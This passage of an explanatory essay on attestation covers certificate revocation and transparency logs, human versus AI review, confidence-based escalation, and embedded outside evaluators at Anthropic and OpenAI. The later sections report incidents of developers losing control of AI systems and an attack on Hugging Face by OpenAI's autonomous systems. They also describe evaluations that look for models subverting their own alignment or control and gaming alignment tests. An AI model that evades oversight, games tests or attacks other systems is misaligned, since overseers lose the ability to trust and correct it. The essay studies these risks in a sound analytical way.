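The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, so the legitimate ones had to be revoked too. Dutch ministries, lawyers and notaries used them, and revoking most of the remaining ones took until November. A court had declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

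Revocation still takes a long time to reach some software. In October 2026 it emerged that eight certificates of eMudhra, another certificate authority, had defective keys that would let an attacker impersonate any website. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Firefox and Chrome blocked them on October 17, the day a researcher reported the fault, and that Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Many other programs never check for revocations and need a software update to block the certificates. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in a blog post by Tsai (2026), expected "a very, very long tail" of forgotten machines and connected devices.

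The web limits the harm from mistaken certificates mainly by making certificates expire sooner. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by certificate authorities and browser makers, describes a certificate as a statement about one point in time that becomes less reliable with age. It calls status services, which report whether a certificate has been revoked, unreliable because they can be slow or inaccurate and need several parties to act. Browsers can enforce an expiry date without contacting another party. The ballot cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 15, 2026, as Stanford University's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* explains. According to DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, those that last less than a week need no revocation service.

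### Public logs

The DigiNotar breach also led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs contain it. The logs let anyone, including a site's owner, find false certificates, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) stresses that they don't stop such certificates from being issued.

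Mistakes in public certificate records get caught only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare without its permission. The certificates were publicly logged, and Cloudflare sells a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. But its own system didn't raise alerts for numerical addresses, and it had left some alerts off because there were too many to read. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare misjudged two private reports before acting on a third message, and Fina revoked the last certificates the next day. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

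The logs worked better in autumn 2026. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* counts 32 certificates that attackers obtained within a week, some for Google's sites. Google blocked the certificates it knew about, then searched the logs and found other organizations that might be affected. Logs can also show that a problem is limited. None of them contained a certificate issued with eMudhra's defective keys, so browsers that require logging can't have accepted one.

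### What carries over to AI verdicts

An AI attester can adopt much of this. It can keep a complete list of its verdicts somewhere that the system itself can't alter, and its status service can confirm only verdicts on that list. It can record which model version gave each verdict, so that it doesn't have to withdraw everything, as DigiNotar did, when one version has a fault. And it can give every approval an expiry date.

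Expiry works less well for AI verdicts, though. A website's owner renews its certificate by proving again that they control its address, so someone who has lost control can't renew. If the same software checks the same doctored selfie 90 days later, it will probably approve it again. Renewal is useful only if the attester collects new evidence or has improved since the last check.

Public logs depend on someone who can recognize a false entry. Google can do this for its own certificates because it knows which ones it asked for. The victims of the ABN AMRO fraud would have recognized accounts they never opened, but a bank can't publish a list of its customers. It could instead help fund a private service that notifies people whenever someone passes an identity check in their name, using contact details that the applicant didn't supply. For code and AI models, nobody can tell from a log entry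 whether the approval was right, but a log could still expose patterns. If customers had been able to compare SOC 2 reports, one of them might have noticed years earlier that hundreds of firms shared the same test results.

The web also has a few browser makers that can block a bad certificate for billions of people in days. No company has that power over landlords and employers. Withdrawal lets a browser refuse future connections, but it can't undo what relying parties have already done. For example, a lender that has already paid an impostor can't easily get its money back.

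### What an attestation should state

A web certificate names its issuer, subject and validity period. An AI attestation needs more, because the relying party also has to judge how good the check was. Here is what the bank in the opening example might issue for its new customer, with all details invented.

| Item | What the attestation states |
|---|---|
| Claim | The account holder was the person named in the passport on December 1, 2026 |
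| Evidence seen | Photograph of the passport, selfie and liveness check; passport chip not read |
| Model version | Face-matching software 4.2, threshold 75, last tested November 3 |
| Measured error rates | Missed 0 of 600 planted fakes (95% limit: 0.5%); refused 2% of honest applicants |
| Human involvement | None |
| Expiry date | March 1, 2027; current status available from the bank |
| How to contest it | The customer, or anyone whose identity it names, can ask for review by a person |

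The landlord can now estimate how likely the approval is to be wrong. If 1% of applicants are impostors and the miss rate is 0.5%, about one approval in 19,000 is wrong. He can also see that nobody read the chip, and that the estimate assumes impostors use fakes like the planted ones. If he wants more certainty before handing over the keys, he can ask to see the passport.

In January the bank learns of a new kind of fake. It plants 60 examples, and version 4.2 misses 24 of them, or 40%. If all impostors had used this technique, about one approval in 240 would be wrong. The bank's records list 20,000 approvals by version 4.2 without a chip reading, so up to about 80 could be impostors, and the bank can't tell which.

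Nearly all of the 20,000 customers are honest, so the bank suspends their attestations instead of revoking them and asks the customers to scan their passport chips and take a new selfie. A version of the AI that has passed a test on the new fakes compares the selfie with the photograph on the chip. The landlord's software downloads the bank's list of suspended attestations every night, so the bank doesn't learn which of its customers he is checking. The software shows him that his tenant's attestation is suspended. She scans her passport the next morning and receives a new attestation with a new expiry date. A landlord who saved the first result in December and never checked the list would have no warning before March 1.

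## Where should a human remain the attester?

The bank's attestation in the last example stated that no human took part in the check. Adding a clerk's approval would make a landlord safer only if the clerk caught the software's mistakes, though the landlord might feel safer either way. Experiments on people who check an AI's verdicts are mostly discouraging.

### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

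Comparing faces is difficult even for people who do it for a living. In 2014 a team led by the psychologist David White had Australian passport officers compare photographs with the people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else, and in a related test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither training nor years of experience predicted which ones, so a bank that wants good checkers has to test them.

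A bank that pays clerks to review its face-matching software's verdicts may make its identity checks less accurate. In five experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock gave people the verdicts of a simulated face-matching system that was right more than 90% of the time. People did better with the system than on their own, but worse than the system did alone. They accepted many of its errors, even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy, and overruled many of its correct verdicts.

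Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In another 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into risk categories after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. They chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

Those suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be, and rarer errors may be even harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A clerk who sees one wrong approval in 970 has an even harder job.

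A human countersignature seems to work best where people alone are better than the AI. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they tended to beat both only when the people alone were more accurate than the AI.

People use an AI's answer differently when they have to decide before seeing it. In a 2021 experiment at Harvard, people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer, but they gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. But in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

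Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes the human's opinion more independent but not necessarily more accurate. That independence can still be useful, because the operator can re-examine the cases where the two opinions differ. The operator should send every such case to a third reader automatically, since someone who has just committed to an answer is unlikely to ask for another opinion.

### Approvals without comments

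Code reviews leave a record, so researchers can look for signs that nobody read the change. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without any comments. When the researchers inspected reviews by hand, superficial ones, which programmers call "LGTM" for "looks good to me", were 3.5 times as common among the silent reviews as among the others, although a silent reviewer may have read the change carefully and had nothing to say. Programmers also tended to add more code after a silent approval, so the reviewer had vouched for a version that was no longer current.

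The study found no clear harm, though. Teams did not reopen the underlying bug reports and tasks significantly more often after silent reviews. Perhaps reviewers are good at judging which changes they can approve silently. Or reopened tasks, like the reverts Vercel counted, may miss most of the damage.

Graphite, which sells code review tools, found a somewhat lower figure in its own data, where reviewers approved 49% of merged pull requests without comment. Among active developers, 8.4% of merged pull requests had several approvals and no comments from any approver. A firm that requires a second approval may therefore just get another one without comment.

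In *The Merge Is the Signature*, the essayist Voss argues that the main problem is how others interpret an approval. A careful reading, a hurried click and an automatic rule all leave the same entry in a project's history, and an auditor will later take that entry as considered judgment. Voss also thinks reviewers lose their best clues when AI writes the code. A tired programmer's mistakes often come with vague names and forgotten cases, which show the reviewer where to look, while AI-written code looks just as polished where it is wrong. This claim is plausible, but Voss doesn't measure the effect.

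An AI review can make the human review even less meaningful. In GitHub's *The executive's guide*, Bauer (2025) warns that developers can mistake an AI review with few comments for proof that the code is sound. If a person then approves the change because the AI found little, the record contains two approvals that both rest on the AI's review.

This is a fairly strong case against making a person approve everything. Voss stops short of that conclusion and concedes that a team couldn't ship anything without trust between colleagues. A small package update that passes its tests is better merged by a rule than left for six weeks until someone approves it without reading it. Voss would keep such rules but permanently label their merges as automatic, record whether AI wrote a change, and name the approver as the person who answers for it. The labels would take almost no effort to add. They would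 mainly help relying parties, since reviewers would catch no more errors than before.

### Fewer cases and more time for each

Supporters of human review can reply that people approve blindly because they have too much to approve. The clerk who countersigned 2,000 approvals a day had about 14 seconds for each. With 100 a day, the clerk would have nearly five minutes for each, enough to read the chip data or phone the applicant.

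Whether this catches more errors depends on which 100 cases the clerk gets. Suppose a careful review catches 80% of the wrong approvals it covers and a hurried one catches 20%. Carefully reviewing 100 cases then catches more than hurrying through all 2,000 only if those 100 contain more than a quarter of the wrong approvals. A random 100 would contain about a twentieth. Vercel's reviewers raised security concerns much more often once they could concentrate on high-risk changes, which suggests that a sensible selection is possible.

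### Escalation by confidence

The most obvious way to select cases for a human to decide is to have the AI attester escalate whatever it is unsure about. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. In this procedure, AI judges pick the better of two answers. If the first judge's confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no automatic verdict, and a person can decide it.

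The operator chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people. The guarantee is then

P(judge agrees with most people, given that its confidence clears the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure finds a suitable threshold in three steps:

1. People compare a few hundred pairs of answers (500 in the main experiments), and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each pair.
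2. Starting from a very high threshold, software counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs that clear it. From this count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
3. The software lowers the threshold little by little and stops before the upper limit exceeds α.

For example, an operator might accept up to 10% disagreement between the judge and people. If 200 pairs clear one threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 10 of them, the observed rate is 5%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be nearly 8%, which is acceptable. If 300 pairs clear a lower threshold and the judge disagrees on 27, the observed rate is 9%, but the true rate could be over 11%, so the software keeps the higher threshold. In the experiments, this allowance was large enough for the guarantee to hold at least nine times in ten.

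An AI judge's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding when a human should judge instead. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 72% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues cut that average gap to less than 10 points by giving the model examples of five people's past choices and asking it to predict each person's new choice separately. Confidence is low if the five predictions conflict.

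A stricter agreement target leaves more cases for people to judge. On chatbot answers, the judges could settle 78% of cases when the target was 80% agreement, but only 61% when it was 85%. On summaries, with a target of 90%, they settled 56%. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 summaries would have to pass more than 4,400 of them to people.

Of the other 5,600 or so, the judges could get about 560 wrong without breaking the guarantee. Nobody would see those errors, because only low-confidence verdicts are escalated to a person.

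The escalated cases tended to be matters of taste. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair, an average of 82% of people agreed with the majority on the escalated cases and 90% on the rest. Escalating such cases is sensible for chatbot answers, but the method suits identity checks less well. A good forgery doesn't look like a borderline case, so five simulated clerks would all agree that the faces match, and the forgery wouldn't be escalated.

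The guarantee also limits only the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. Software could confidently approve every impostor and still meet a 10% limit if impostors were rare.

Finally, the calibration cases have to resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and then judging answers from others, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. But those answers weren't designed to fool the judge, whereas criminals who invent a new kind of fake look for the inputs that the software accepts with confidence. An operator therefore needs to have people check some of the confident verdicts too, chosen partly at random and partly by how much harm a mistake would do.

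### What makes a case worth a person's time

Some mistakes do little harm because someone can undo them. A website's owner can restore yesterday's version in minutes, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies. Someone also has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. Massachusetts rescored 1,400 essays without much trouble once a teacher had spotted the problem.

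A human attester also adds little when anyone can easily check the verdict, as with a sum that a calculator can repeat. Claims about the safety of an AI model are very hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Without a reliable check, nobody knows the error rate of either an AI attester or a human expert. This removes the best argument for relying on the AI, but it doesn't show that human experts would do better.

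Whether the subject gains by deceiving the attester also matters. A colleague who changes the color of a button has no reason to hide anything from a reviewer, but the attacker at Todoist did. An attacker may also be able to reuse one successful trick wherever the same software runs, whereas clerks make different mistakes from one another. But given how the passport officers did, a bank shouldn't just have a clerk compare the same two faces. The clerk should also have evidence that the applicant didn't supply, for example from calling an employer on a number the bank looked up itself.

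British passport rules bar relatives from vouching for an applicant, and AI attesters can have similarly close ties to what they vouch for. A judge from the same developer as the model it grades is likely to share some of the model's errors, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result. Replacing the judge with a human employee of that developer would remove the shared errors but not the commercial interest. An accountant who gets most clients from one compliance platform has a similar conflict of interest. These problems are a reason to choose an outside attester, which could be a person or another organization's software.

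When many people rely on an attestation, a mistake does more harm, but a careful check also costs less per person. If an expert's review costs €500 and five organizations rely on it, each one's share is €100. If 100,000 products include the reviewed package, the cost is half a cent per product. Widely used packages are therefore among the best places to use human reviewers, although the volunteers who maintain them often have nobody to charge for the review.

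Some decisions need a person who can answer questions about them. A student who fails an exam can ask an examiner why an argument earned no marks, and the examiner may realize that it deserved some. A language model can also produce an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what determined the mark. Public decisions raise the same need. In September 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR (a nonprofit that tests leading models) and Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) to be briefed on incidents in which developers had lost control of AI systems. Legislators can press such people on what they knew and remember their answers at the next meeting. Such questioning works only if the people had the power to refuse approval, for the same reasons that it is unfair to hold a powerless clerk liable.

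Software can attest alone if people can quickly notice and undo a mistake and the subject has no reason to cheat, even if a careful person would be slightly more accurate. A person should attest if a mistake would be permanent and someone is trying to cause it, or if the stakes are high and nobody has been able to measure the software's error rate. Between these extremes, people can decide doubtful cases, appeals and a random sample.

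| | Identity check | Compliance report | Exam score | Code approval | Model safety verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo a mistake? | The account, yes; the stolen money, rarely | Yes, but customers have already shared their data | Yes, until someone else gets the place | In minutes on a website; slowly in a package | Not after the weights are public |
| Is the verdict cheap to check? | Yes for a passport chip; no for a doctored face | Yes for computer settings; no for whether staff follow the rules | Yes, by rereading the essay | Partly, by running tests | No |
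| Does the subject gain by deception? | Impostors do | Yes, the firm wants customers | Yes, if admission depends on it | Colleagues rarely; attackers do | The developer may; the model might |
| Is the attester related to the subject? | Rarely | Sometimes, through the platform | Rarely | Often, if one model writes and reviews | Often |
| How many rely on it? | A bank and a few others | The firm's business customers | A few schools or universities | One firm's users, or millions | Potentially everyone |
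| Must someone answer for it? | For refusals and disputes | Yes | On appeal | For sensitive code | Yes |
| **Best place for a human** | Doubtful cases, refusals and large sums | Designs the tests and signs | Borderline scores, appeals and a random sample | Security, payments and shared packages | Attests, from outside the developer |

The table gives people a limited role in identity checks, despite the harm at ABN AMRO, because good software probably compares ordinary faces better than most clerks do. A bank can also get more protection from reading the passport chip than from a second look at a selfie. People are more useful for reviewing refusals. In the earlier example, more than two-thirds of refused applicants should have passed, and a person can meet them, hear about a recent change of name and accept another document.

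For compliance reports, the table mostly describes what the rules already require. The Delve allegations concern accountants who supposedly signed without doing their part.

Whether a human should approve a code change depends on the stakes, which vary widely within one product. A firm can let AI approve changes to documentation and styling and still have a person read every change to the login page. That person should not be the author of the change, and should form an opinion before reading the AI's review.

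### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the last column, human attesters should come from outside the developer, and in autumn 2026 two leading developers began to let some in. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a recent attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while a company uses it internally, where the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it has an interest in more access, but nobody can find a fault in the training process from tests of the final product alone.

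Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compares the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish what it finds.

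OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Some work under much narrower terms than METR does at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
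| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |

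According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will look for signs that models subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. The team will also examine whether anyone could detect such behavior in a model's reasoning. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

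Goodfire's case shows how hard it is to keep an attester independent of its subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Transluce avoids the most direct conflict by taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

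Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

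One of Apollo's terms is especially awkward for an independent attester. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the same fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If Apollo relies on OpenAI's confirmation, OpenAI is vouching for itself and Apollo is passing the statement on. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

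METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how useful such disclosures are. On November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

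Like the landlord, readers of that assessment have a conclusion without most of the evidence. They are better off because they know roughly what they haven't seen and because the people who did see it don't work for the company. They still can't weigh the evidence themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

On the same day, METR showed that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An AI judge could have reached the same view, but a developer could have changed its prompt or used another judge, and outsiders might never have known. If Anthropic had tried to change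 METR's instructions or replace it, METR could have told people.

Independent evaluators can still be inaccurate. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, EconoTimes reports. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. Transluce will have many transcripts and only six weeks, so it will probably need software to choose which ones its staff read. If that software is an AI judge, the people who sign the report will be vouching for many transcripts that no human has read.

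A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. The committee can therefore check whether the redactions hid anything important, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.
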